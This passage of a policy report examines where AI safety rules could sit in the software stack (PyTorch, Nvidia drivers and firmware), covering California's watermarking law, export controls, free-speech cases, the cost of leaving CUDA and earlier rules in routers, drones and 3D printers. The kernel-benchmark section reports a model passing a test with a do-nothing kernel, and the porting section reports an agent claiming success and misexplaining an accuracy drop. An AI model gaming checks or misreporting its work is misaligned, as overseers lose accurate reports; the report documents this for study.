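2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and distributing the system, including any copies, and to report which it has done.
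4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

A licensee could therefore continue for up to seven days after discovery (72 hours plus 96 hours). But the developer no longer has to revoke anything. It can tell licensees about the law without making it a term of the licence, much as the Open Source Definition permits for export controls. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described an earlier version of the licensing changes as a way to fit common licensing practices.

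The word "identifiable" matters for open models because developers usually don't know who has downloaded them. Under SB 1000, developers also need not monitor or investigate their licensees. Even so, the trade group TechNet complained in June that the bill left developers to police the companies that use their systems. The law can reach a known business that has removed the marking, but probably not an anonymous hobbyist.

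Another change partly compensates for this. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Someone who publishes a fork of an image generator may therefore count as a developer with the same duties as the original one.

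The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will also prohibit websites that offer models for download from "knowingly" making available a system that does not add the required marking.

| Date | Who is affected | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Developers with over a million monthly users | Add hidden markings; revoke the licences of those who remove them |
| 30 September 2026 | All developers of publicly accessible generators | Add hidden markings; follow the new procedure for licensees |
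| 1 January 2027 | Sites offering source code or weights | Do not knowingly host systems that lack the markings |
| 1 January 2027 | Large social media and other online platforms | Detect standard markings and show them to users |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Embed markings in recordings by default |

An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), put a stricter duty on hosting sites because it lacked the word "knowingly". It also banned tools designed mainly to remove the markings, much as Section 1201 bans tools for bypassing copy protection, but the final law omits this ban. A second amendment of September 2026, AB 2713, revised the duties of large online platforms but not those of hosting sites, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026).

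Without the word "knowingly", a large site would have had to test everything it hosted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face, the best-known site for AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. The final wording lets a site wait until it learns about a violation, for instance from a complaint. It is still unclear how the duty will apply to a model like the original Stable Diffusion, whose weights contained no watermarking function. A site might offer the weights alone and argue that whoever writes the surrounding program is responsible for watermarking.

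Violations carry a civil penalty of $5,000. For developers, large platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored the law for 30 days could owe $150,000. The daily penalty clause omits hosting sites, so they may face much smaller fines.

The Act has been in force for only four months, so it is too early to judge its effect. Even if it works, it can't protect the marking after an image leaves the system. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, ordinary software can strip a watermark fairly easily.

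PyTorch and JAX are not image generators, so the Act's duties don't apply to them. A similar law for frameworks could bar code-hosting sites from knowingly offering forks that lack a required logging rule. Careless operators would then have more trouble finding an unrestricted version, but a laboratory with a private fork would not need a hosting site.

### What Nvidia opened and what it kept

Nvidia first published the source code of its Linux kernel driver modules in May 2022. CUDA's user-mode driver, the graphics libraries and the signed firmware stayed closed.

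The published modules support only Turing and later GPUs because they depend on the firmware that took over much of the driver's work. Nvidia could therefore publish the host code without revealing how the GPU performs that work.

Operators can remove a log or a permission check from Nvidia's driver modules, but they have less freedom than with PyTorch because Nvidia's instructions require the modules, firmware and closed user-mode components to come from matching releases. Someone who maintains modified modules must update them for each new driver release.

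Nvidia's mining limiter protected a rule in the driver by making the card check the driver's signature. The same check on today's kernel modules would reject every version that operators built themselves, including harmless ones. Nvidia would have to either give up much of the benefit of publishing the source, or put the rule in the firmware and leave the modules open.

### Could the United States ban unrestricted versions?

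Congress could prohibit operators from running large training jobs on software that lacks a required rule. Such a law would regulate what companies do with their machines, so they would have little basis for calling it censorship. A ban on publishing unrestricted software would be much harder to defend.

Export controls offer little help because the US Export Administration Regulations generally exclude published software, meaning software available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. PyTorch qualifies, and so would a public fork with a safety rule removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore can't use ordinary export licensing to keep that fork from a Chinese laboratory. The exclusion does not cover a modified version that a company keeps secret.

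The government can narrow the exclusion by changing the regulations. Since 2020, the regulations have covered certain files for 3D-printing guns, even if they are posted online. But when the government announced export controls on the weights of advanced AI models in January 2025, it exempted published weights. It dropped the whole rule that May.

A broader ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Three cases from around 2000 concern the publication of code:

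- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged the requirement to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, finding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before it could do so, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.
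- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security could still justify some restrictions.
- *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) arose from the program that removed the encryption from DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech, but it upheld an order against a magazine publisher who had posted the program and linked to other copies. The order was aimed at what the program did, rather than at the ideas it expressed.

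A rule requiring government approval to publish a framework would resemble the system in *Bernstein* and probably be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. A narrow ban on distributing tools whose main purpose is to remove a safety rule would be closer to *Corley*. The government would still have to show that the ban served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. That would be difficult to show for a ban on a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch, since nearly all its uses are lawful.

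Courts have not settled whether model weights receive as much protection as source code. They might receive less, because *Junger* relied on programmers being able to read code and learn from it, and nobody can read the ideas in a list of billions of numbers. California's duty on hosting sites applies to both source code and weights, so a challenge to it could become a test case. Legal challenges have already blocked two of the state's laws on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, although those laws targeted the content rather than the software that produces it.

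Even if the courts upheld a ban, it would bind only people and companies within reach of American law. Copies of PyTorch already exist worldwide, and a developer in another country could publish the unrestricted fork there.

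## How hard is it to leave the dominant software?

Operators who dislike a rule in PyTorch can edit it out, but to avoid a rule in Nvidia's signed firmware they have to switch to other chips, which need different compilers, libraries and drivers. The harder that switch is, the more burdensome a rule in Nvidia's software can become before customers leave.

### How dominant are Nvidia and PyTorch?

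Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest, according to January 2026 data from Epoch AI. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to put the share of Google's chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), at 18.2% at the end of 2025, or 3.81 million of 20.93 million "H100-equivalents". This unit compares chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software stability, so the conversion is approximate.

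Nvidia's share looks much higher in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for 44,715 of the 49,339 chip mentions in AI papers this year, or about 91%. AMD's mentions nearly doubled, but only to 472. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7%, although Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Paper mentions are therefore a poor guide to what the largest companies use, though a reasonable one for university researchers.

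The same is true of frameworks. The Linux Foundation, PyTorch's parent organisation, reported in late 2024 that PyTorch had a 63% adoption rate for training models. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows that PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow, Google's older framework, on the data-science site Kaggle since late 2023. Cai and colleagues cite a count in which JAX appeared in only 4.2% of the framework-based code released with papers in 2024. Yet Google trains its Gemini models with JAX, so a rule in PyTorch would reach most researchers but miss a leading developer.

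The biggest buyers are also spreading their orders. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But its disclosed contracts cover 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, of which Air Street Press attributes only 10 to Nvidia, 6 to AMD and 10 to custom chips made with Broadcom. Anthropic's disclosed contracts include 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 of other systems. Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Even so, a few companies could shift the market quickly, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

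### What ties users to CUDA

A program that uses only PyTorch's ordinary operations may need few changes to run on an AMD GPU. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts commands with "cuda" in their names. Code written at a lower level than PyTorch is harder to move. Developers write their own compute kernels for the slowest operations and tune them to the memory and matrix units of a particular Nvidia chip. They also rely on Nvidia's libraries for matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs, and on its tools for diagnosing slow programs. Engineers take years to learn all this, and much of that knowledge is of little use on another company's chip.

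Lattner (2025) argues in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* that Nvidia's rivals are competing with an entire industry. Researchers publish new methods with code tuned for Nvidia's latest chips. A rival must then make each method work with many models, number formats and frameworks, and the number of combinations grows faster than its programmers can handle. Lattner runs Modular, which sells an alternative to CUDA, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

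An experiment with Huawei's chips supports his argument. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a program for training a small language model, which volunteers had heavily optimised for Nvidia GPUs, and moved it to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Training took 128 seconds on eight H100s and 563 seconds on eight Ascend chips, 4.4 times as long. The 910C has roughly 76% of the H100's peak speed, which alone would raise the time to only about 168 seconds. Differences in memory and networking may explain some of the remaining gap, but the compiler probably explains much of it. The H100s needed 338 seconds without PyTorch's compiler, and Huawei's compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program.

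### The rival stacks

| Chips | Vendor's software | Frameworks | Large users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | XLA | JAX; PyTorch through TorchTPU | Google, Anthropic |
| Amazon's Trainium | Neuron | PyTorch, JAX | Anthropic |
| AMD's Instinct GPUs | ROCm | PyTorch, JAX | Meta and Microsoft, mainly to run finished models; OpenAI has a large order |
| Huawei's Ascend | CANN | MindSpore; PyTorch through an adapter | Huawei and other Chinese developers |

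Google and Anthropic show that frontier AI does not depend on CUDA. Google trains Gemini on TPUs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, and Anthropic says it uses TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. A company that already maintains its software for three kinds of chip could move work away from Nvidia much faster than one whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips.

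The move is also becoming easier for PyTorch users. In October 2026 Google and Meta open-sourced TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch run its operations on a TPU one at a time, as it does on a GPU. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had an AI agent adapt a small language-model experiment to TorchTPU. The agent changed none of the original files and added only 28 lines of executable code. Training on the TPU ran 1.86 times as fast as on an Nvidia L4 and cost 25% less, with nearly the same accuracy. The L4 is a small GPU, so the result is weak evidence of how TPUs compare with Nvidia's best chips.

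The PyTorch Foundation (2026) has a working group that helps makers of new chips connect them to PyTorch. This makes developers less dependent on Nvidia and more dependent on PyTorch. A developer could avoid a rule in Nvidia's firmware by changing chips, but a rule in PyTorch would still apply on the new chips unless the developer also forked the framework.

### Translators and Nvidia's licence

A developer can also run a CUDA program on another company's chips without rewriting it. ZLUDA, an open-source project started by Andrzej Janik, supplies its own version of the library that programs use to reach Nvidia's driver. This version accepts the same requests but converts the program's compiled code into instructions for AMD GPUs.

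AMD funded ZLUDA for about two years. When the funding ended, Janik published the code in February 2024. AMD's lawyers later disputed that he had valid permission, and Janik withdrew the AMD-funded work and started again from an older version with a new backer. It is risky to base a billion-dollar cluster on a project that can lose two years of work in a legal dispute.

Nvidia's licence for its CUDA development tools forbids users to reverse-engineer the tools' output to translate it for other companies' chips. Nvidia added the term to the online licence in 2021, and it attracted wide attention in 2024. The term seems to cover translators that work on compiled programs, such as ZLUDA. It doesn't stop developers from converting their own source code, which they can do with AMD's free HIPIFY tool.

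No well-known court case has tested the term. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of part of Java's programming interface was fair use, which helps anyone who writes a substitute for CUDA's interface. But that ruling concerned copyright, so a user could still be in breach of contract. Under European Union law, a contract cannot prohibit decompiling a program where this is indispensable for making other software work with it.

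Speed may be a bigger obstacle than the licence. Lattner argues that translating CUDA code lets it run on other chips but never gives great performance, because programmers write modern CUDA kernels around the matrix units and memory of a specific Nvidia chip. An operator who accepted the slowdown and moved to AMD GPUs would escape any rule enforced by Nvidia's driver or firmware, since neither runs on AMD hardware.

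### AI systems that write chip code

AI systems can now do some of the expert work that has kept developers on CUDA. In February 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model must replace PyTorch code with faster GPU kernels. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best models of the time matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty, ten rounds of revision with feedback raised the success rate of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, from 36% to 72%.

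By May 2026 models could nearly always write a correct kernel, but not necessarily a fast one. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) gave seven models five independent tries at each task, without feedback. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 96–99% of the tasks, depending on their difficulty, and its correct kernels averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. Under KernelBench's original rules the model had scored 1.43, partly because PyTorch was run without a faster arithmetic mode that users can switch on with one line of code.

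Some of the apparent gains came from cheating. One task was to replace every negative number in a list with zero, but the test lists contained none, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the list unchanged. The original test recorded this as a 374-fold speed-up.

Agents that can run their code, measure it and revise it do much better. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* solved all 250 tasks, and on the 100 simplest, its kernels averaged 1.56 times the speed of those from PyTorch's default compiler. A University of Washington team won one track of a May 2026 contest, which had 245 submissions, with kernels that no human had written or edited (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*).

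Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports a larger gain on a harder test, KernelBench-Mega. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a "megakernel", a single kernel that does work normally split across many, and it ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch version. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the result also appears on the benchmark's official leaderboard.

The most direct evidence on Nvidia's libraries comes from *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026), which describes an agent that wrote attention kernels without using any Nvidia library. Across a range of settings, the kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the fastest available alternative on Hopper GPUs and 1.07 times on Blackwell. The alternatives included Nvidia's closed library, cuDNN, and the kernels were faster than it in 111 of 145 settings on Hopper. A developer could therefore avoid a rule in cuDNN, at least for this operation,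 without losing speed. But the kernels are CUDA programs that need an Nvidia GPU, so a rule in the driver or firmware would still apply.

Agents also write code for other companies' chips. Meta's KernelEvolve produces kernels for several kinds of chip that serve its advertising models, according to *Import AI 439* (Clark, 2026). AMD's *AgentKernelArena* tests agents on 214 tasks for AMD's GPUs, including converting PyTorch operations. On 30 October 2026, an AI system called *ForgeKernel* (2026) ranked first on public leaderboards for three of Huawei's Ascend chips. These leaderboards compare entries with one another and don't show whether Ascend chips now match Nvidia's.

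### Can AI move a whole project?

A company that leaves Nvidia has to move complete training programs, including their data handling, libraries and communication between chips. Cai and colleagues gave AI agents 20 PyTorch projects that ran on GPUs and asked for JAX versions that ran on TPUs and reproduced the original results. The researchers told an agent which experiment they were checking only after it had failed. It could then try again by changing only the script that ran the experiment, still without knowing the figure it had to reach. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 12 projects at first and 15 after the second try, at an average cost of $92 per project. GPT-5.6-sol finished with nine, and the final success rate across all seven agents averaged 31%.

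Translating the code was easier than making it work on TPUs. In an earlier trial that stayed on GPUs, GPT-5.5 converted 12 projects from PyTorch to JAX and passed 116 of 117 strict checks. On TPUs, about half the failures came from code that crashed or gave worse results there. Opus 5 was unusual in running each experiment to the end and comparing its result with the published one before submitting its work.

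Sun and colleagues kept PyTorch and changed only the hardware. Their agent, Claude Opus 5.5, moved eight of ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. The median project took under two hours and cost $9.74 in usage fees, though humans had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message.

Silent failures are the most worrying for a large developer. In one project, the original program averaged the adjustments suggested by 32 examples and then capped the size of the average. When the agent spread the examples over four chips, an old library applied the cap on each chip before averaging, which probably explains why accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%. The agent reported success, and when the researchers asked about the drop, it gave an explanation that their other tests ruled out. Such a mistake would be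 harder to find in a frontier training run, which uses tens of thousands of chips, and repeating the run would be far more expensive.

Agents can also recover some of the lost speed. Chen and colleagues showed an agent how PyTorch's compiler had improved a program on Nvidia GPUs and let it look for similar improvements on Ascend chips. Within 12 hours, the agent cut the training time from 563 seconds to an average of 283 seconds. On four other training programs, the Ascend chips initially took 2.8 times as long as Nvidia's, and the agent reduced this to 1.5 times.

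### What leaving would cost

Suppose a company with a $1 billion cluster needs 50 engineers for a year to move its software, at $500,000 each. They would cost $25 million, or 2.5% of the cluster's price. If AI agents halved the work, the company would save $12.5 million, which would hardly affect its decision about whether to switch. The saving would matter more to smaller operators, because the same team would cost a quarter of the price of a $100 million cluster.

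The sum leaves out several costs that could be much larger:

- **Delay.** If the cluster stays useful for four years, each idle month wastes about $21 million. A little over five weeks of idleness would cost as much as the engineers.
- **Slower chips.** Epoch AI's data price an H100 at $25,000 and an Ascend 910C at $20,000. If the Ascend takes 2.8 times as long, matching one H100 requires $56,000 worth of chips. At 1.5 times, it requires $30,000.
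- **New hardware.** The company can't install Google's or Huawei's firmware on an Nvidia GPU. It has to sell its old chips, or wait until it would have replaced them anyway.
- **Testing and upkeep.** The company would have to repeat training runs to check the results, and might maintain both versions for years. Testing changes to PyTorch alone costs more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation, although Meta, Amazon and others share the bill.

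On these figures, AI would help most by making software faster, rather than by making engineering cheaper. To match $1 billion worth of H100s, a buyer would need $2.24 billion worth of Ascend chips before the agent's improvements and $1.2 billion afterwards. The estimate assumes that results from small training programs carry over to large ones, and it excludes the cost of electricity and buildings.

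A company that objected to a safety rule would compare these costs with the cost of obeying it. A log that slowed a $1 billion cluster by 0.1% would cost $1 million, which is too little to make anyone change chips. A rule that wasted 10% of the cluster would cost $100 million, enough to pay for the engineers and more than three months of delay. A company that expected a regulator to refuse it a licence would have a much stronger reason to leave.

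### Covering one stack or all of them

If a rule existed only in Nvidia's software, the customers most affected would be the first to look elsewhere, and the largest already have other suppliers. The threat of losing them would make Nvidia reluctant to adopt a strict rule on its own. The limited supply of other chips would slow their move, because a developer can't switch to TPUs or Trainium chips that somebody else has already reserved.

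A rule that covered every major stack would remove this escape, but it would need at least Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to cooperate. Each has its own firmware and drivers, so engineers would have to build and test the rule separately for each.

The first four designers are American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, including both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Unless Huawei has sold far more abroad than seems likely, American law could therefore reach the designers of around 95% of the total. This puts the United States in a strong position to impose logging rules and modest limits, which would burden customers too little to drive many of them to Huawei.

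The dominant software is a weaker enforcement point for strict limits on training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a country that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. A strict American rule would also give other countries a reason to buy Huawei's chips, and the 5% could grow.

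### China's attempt to leave

China has been reducing its dependence on American technology since before anyone seriously proposed safety rules for chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the government had told state-owned companies, in a 2022 directive known as Document 79, to replace foreign software by 2027. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. These policies and the official inquiry into possible backdoors in Nvidia's H20 give Chinese companies reasons to switch that have little to do with speed or price.

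Huawei has tried to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's software. It open-sourced its framework, MindSpore, in 2020. In 2025 it promised to open most of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, by the end of the year, and to prioritize support for PyTorch. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, though Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports.

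Developers have had mixed results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips at the authorities' urging, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend chips to run models. In January 2026 another Chinese company, Zhipu, announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. Training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a frontier language model.

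Chinese developers have made less effort to abandon PyTorch. Huawei maintains an adapter for it, which Chen and colleagues used in their experiments. FlagGems, a Chinese library of kernels for several makes of chip, joined PyTorch's official collection of related projects in late 2025. China has little reason to leave an open framework, since nobody can withdraw the copies it already has. Of all the parts of the stack, China is trying hardest to replace Nvidia's closed firmware, which is where an American rule would be hardest to remove.

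## What happened when laws put duties into other general-purpose software?

California's watermarking law is too new to judge, but governments and companies have much longer experience building public rules into other general-purpose software. They have tried to keep Wi-Fi routers within radio limits, stop image editors from copying banknotes and keep drones away from airports. American states have recently added laws on operating systems and 3D printers.

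| Product | Rule | Who had to build it in | Who could change the code | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi routers | Keep the radio within approved limits | Manufacturers, by law | The manufacturer, and owners if the router accepted other firmware | In force |
| Image editors and printers | Refuse to copy banknotes | Nobody; companies volunteered | The vendor | In use for over 20 years |
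| Drones | Refuse to enter restricted airspace | Nobody; the manufacturer DJI volunteered | DJI | Replaced by warnings in the US and Europe |
| Operating systems | Ask the user's age and pass an age range to apps | Providers, by law from January 2027 | The provider, or anyone if the system is open source | Open-source systems exempt before the start |
| 3D printers | Refuse to print gun parts | Manufacturers, by law, if a workable standard appears | The manufacturer, and owners if the firmware is open | Not yet in force |

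### Routers and the radio rules

A router's firmware determines which channels its radio uses and how strongly it transmits. Routers share some channels in the 5 GHz band with weather radar near airports, so a badly configured router can interfere with it. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, adopted rules requiring manufacturers of 5 GHz devices to stop people from changing the software in ways that took the radio outside its approved limits. Manufacturers had until June 2016 to make all the devices they sold comply.

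The rule concerned only the radio, but some owners replace a router's entire firmware with an open-source version to get security fixes or extra features. In March 2015 the FCC published a list of software security requirements, in which it asked manufacturers how they prevented such replacements. Locking out all other firmware was probably the cheapest way to comply. TP-Link, a large Chinese manufacturer, locked its routers. Asus promised to keep supporting open-source developers, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016), so the digital rights group EFF exaggerated when it blamed the policy for shutting those developers out of routers entirely.

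In August 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case over its own router software, which had let users change the country setting so that the router could transmit above the US power limit on some channels. The case did not involve open-source firmware. But TP-Link's fix also blocked all other changes to the software, and the FCC objected that this went too far, according to the lawyers' site CommLawBlog (2016). In the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chipmakers so that owners could install other firmware. Techdirt pointed out that the violation was in the 2.4 GHz band, while the software rules covered 5 GHz, so the FCC had used this case to correct a side effect of a different rule.

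Manufacturers could protect the radio without locking everything else. Linksys, another manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would store the radio settings separately from the firmware that owners could replace. Nvidia's signed firmware and open kernel driver would allow a similar division. The FCC's rule is still in force, but the settlement does not show whether interference with radar has fallen.

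### Banknotes in image editors

The longest-lasting voluntary rule protects banknotes. In 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting with home computers. By March 2004, "several leading" hardware and software manufacturers had voluntarily adopted the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System, according to the Bank for International Settlements (2004).

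Central banks include a digital watermark in the design of their banknotes. Software that contains a detector for this mark refuses to process images of the notes. A spokeswoman for the US Federal Reserve said the central banks gave the code to the industry for free, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from saying how many companies used it (Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004)). Adobe added the detector to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003, about three months before the press reported it.

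Free editors such as GIMP do not include the detector. An open-source project could hardly publish code received under a confidentiality agreement, and any user could delete the check. The central banks have tolerated this gap for two decades. Their system therefore works best against casual counterfeiters who use whatever software they already have.

There is little public evidence of how much counterfeiting the system prevents. Central banks also redesign their notes and police forces pursue counterfeiters, so a change in the number of fakes could not be attributed to the detector alone. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *About CBCDG* lists 36 member institutions. Their contract with Digimarc, which supplies the watermark, runs to the end of 2029 (Digimarc, 2022). The members evidently think the system is worth paying for, which is some evidence that it helps, but they have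 not published figures that outsiders could check.

Companies had little reason to refuse. They received the detector free, few customers needed to copy banknotes, and the group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the detector does not noticeably slow a product or track its users. A software company might accept an AI safety rule just as readily if it only required the software to record a few facts about very large training runs.

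### DJI's disappearing no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI made about 70% of the world's drones in 2024, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, which compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. If a pilot tried to fly into one, the app displayed a warning and the drone would not enter (Fortune, 2015). DJI extended the maps over the following years and made at least one update "mandatory", though US law required neither the geofencing nor the updates.

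On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the restriction in the United States. Its apps now use maps from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and show former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI 2025), where pilots see a warning but can still fly. DJI had described geofencing as a voluntary feature introduced when there were few formal rules for drones, according to DroneNews.Africa's *Latest DJI update ditches geofencing restrictions in the US*.

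Some people suspected DJI of retaliating against American politicians who were trying to ban its products. *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the company quickly denied this. The denial is plausible because DJI had begun the same change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany a year earlier, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. Political pressure may still have made the company less willing to do unpaid work for American regulators.

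The update replaced a usage limit with a reminder. The FAA still has Remote ID for detection, a system through which most drones broadcast their identity and position. But owners of drones under 250 grams can turn it off, and the update removed the geofence from those drones too, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Days before the update, a DJI drone in this weight class hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and put it temporarily out of service. DJI's old restrictions were still in place and did not prevent the collision, so the geofence was not a complete safeguard even before the update.

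DJI could remove the rule with a software update, as easily as it had introduced it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement has the same weakness. A government that depends on a company's voluntary rule needs a legal duty or a replacement ready for when the company drops it.

### California's age signal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems to collect the main user's age or date of birth when somebody sets up an account on a phone or computer. The operating system then gives apps and app stores a signal that places the user in one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A developer that receives the signal can no longer claim not to know the user's age.

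The Act relies on "a self-reported age declaration with no verification" (TechRadar, 2026), so it works mainly for parents who set up their children's devices honestly. The declaration is similar to a framework asking developers to declare the size of a training run.

The original Act applied to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system. Tom's Hardware noted that this included Windows, Apple's systems and Linux distributions, which are versions of the open-source Linux operating system. Volunteers run many of these distributions and have no staff to build or maintain an age signal. Users can also remove any feature they dislike. Biometric Update's *California’s OS-based age verification law challenges open-source community* reports that some projects chose to block access rather than comply. A licence that excluded Californians would conflict with the Open Source Definition.

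Lawmakers exempted open-source operating systems from California's age-signal duty. Buffy Wicks, who wrote the Act, introduced the amendment, AB 1856, in February 2026 after Linux developers and EFF raised concerns. It passed the state Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0, CyberInsider (2026) reported, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an earlier version that would also have made web browsers and websites collect ages, according to ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026).

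The exemption may cause disputes over mixed products. Most of Android's code is open source, for example, but the version on most phones also includes Google's closed software. A literal reading of the words "or application" might even exempt Microsoft, because it publishes some open-source programs, though a court would be unlikely to accept that reading.

Companies that remain covered face penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to provide the signal for 10,000 children could owe $25 million. These penalties give Apple and Microsoft a strong reason to comply. As ID Tech Wire points out, such a system assumes "an identifiable operator who can be held accountable", but open-source projects often have no such operator.

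### Gun parts and 3D printers

The most ambitious of the five rules would require 3D printers to detect and block attempts to make gun parts. A user normally starts with a file that describes a shape. A program called a slicer turns the shape into layer-by-layer instructions, which the printer's firmware carries out. This resembles the path from PyTorch through a compiler to a chip, and it presents a similar choice about where to put the check. It could examine the design file, which contains the most information about the object, or run in the firmware, which has the most control over whether the printer makes it.

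New York acted first, with a law signed on 27 May 2026. It defines "blocking technology" as hardware, software or firmware that keeps a 3D printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked the file. A working group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and a state agency then has nine months to turn them into regulations. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the agency does not have to issue regulations until the group reverses that decision, according to the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026). In *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, Stevenson expects nothing to happen before about 2029.

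California's bill, AB 2047, began with much stricter terms. A June version, described in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), would have made manufacturers declare that each model had blocking technology and would have banned the sale of other printers from December 2029. Its two main design options were to put the detector in the printer's firmware or to make the printer accept instructions only from one approved slicer that contained the detector. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the detector in order to make guns.

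EFF had objected to the bill as introduced, which made it a misdemeanour for owners to disable the detector. EFF believed this would effectively have criminalised open-source firmware. It also feared that manufacturers would use the rule to tie customers to their own software and supplies, and that owners could not legally resell a printer once its manufacturer stopped updating the detector. The opponents in June included the Free Software Foundation, the repair company iFixit, aerospace firms and the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm.

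In August lawmakers replaced the fixed deadlines with a wait for ASTM International, an organisation that writes industry standards, as Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reported. Newsom signed the weaker version on 26 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the duty can take effect only through these steps:

1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
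2. If it has, and the standard demonstrates that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements.
3. One year later, nobody may sell a printer in California without technology that meets them.

If the department finds a suitable standard at the first check and uses its full two years, the ban will begin in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop looking and the ban may never begin.

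The final text also omits the crime of disabling the detector. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt. Their owners can keep using them, but the final ban on sales, unlike the June version, has no explicit exception for second-hand printers. The department may add exceptions later.

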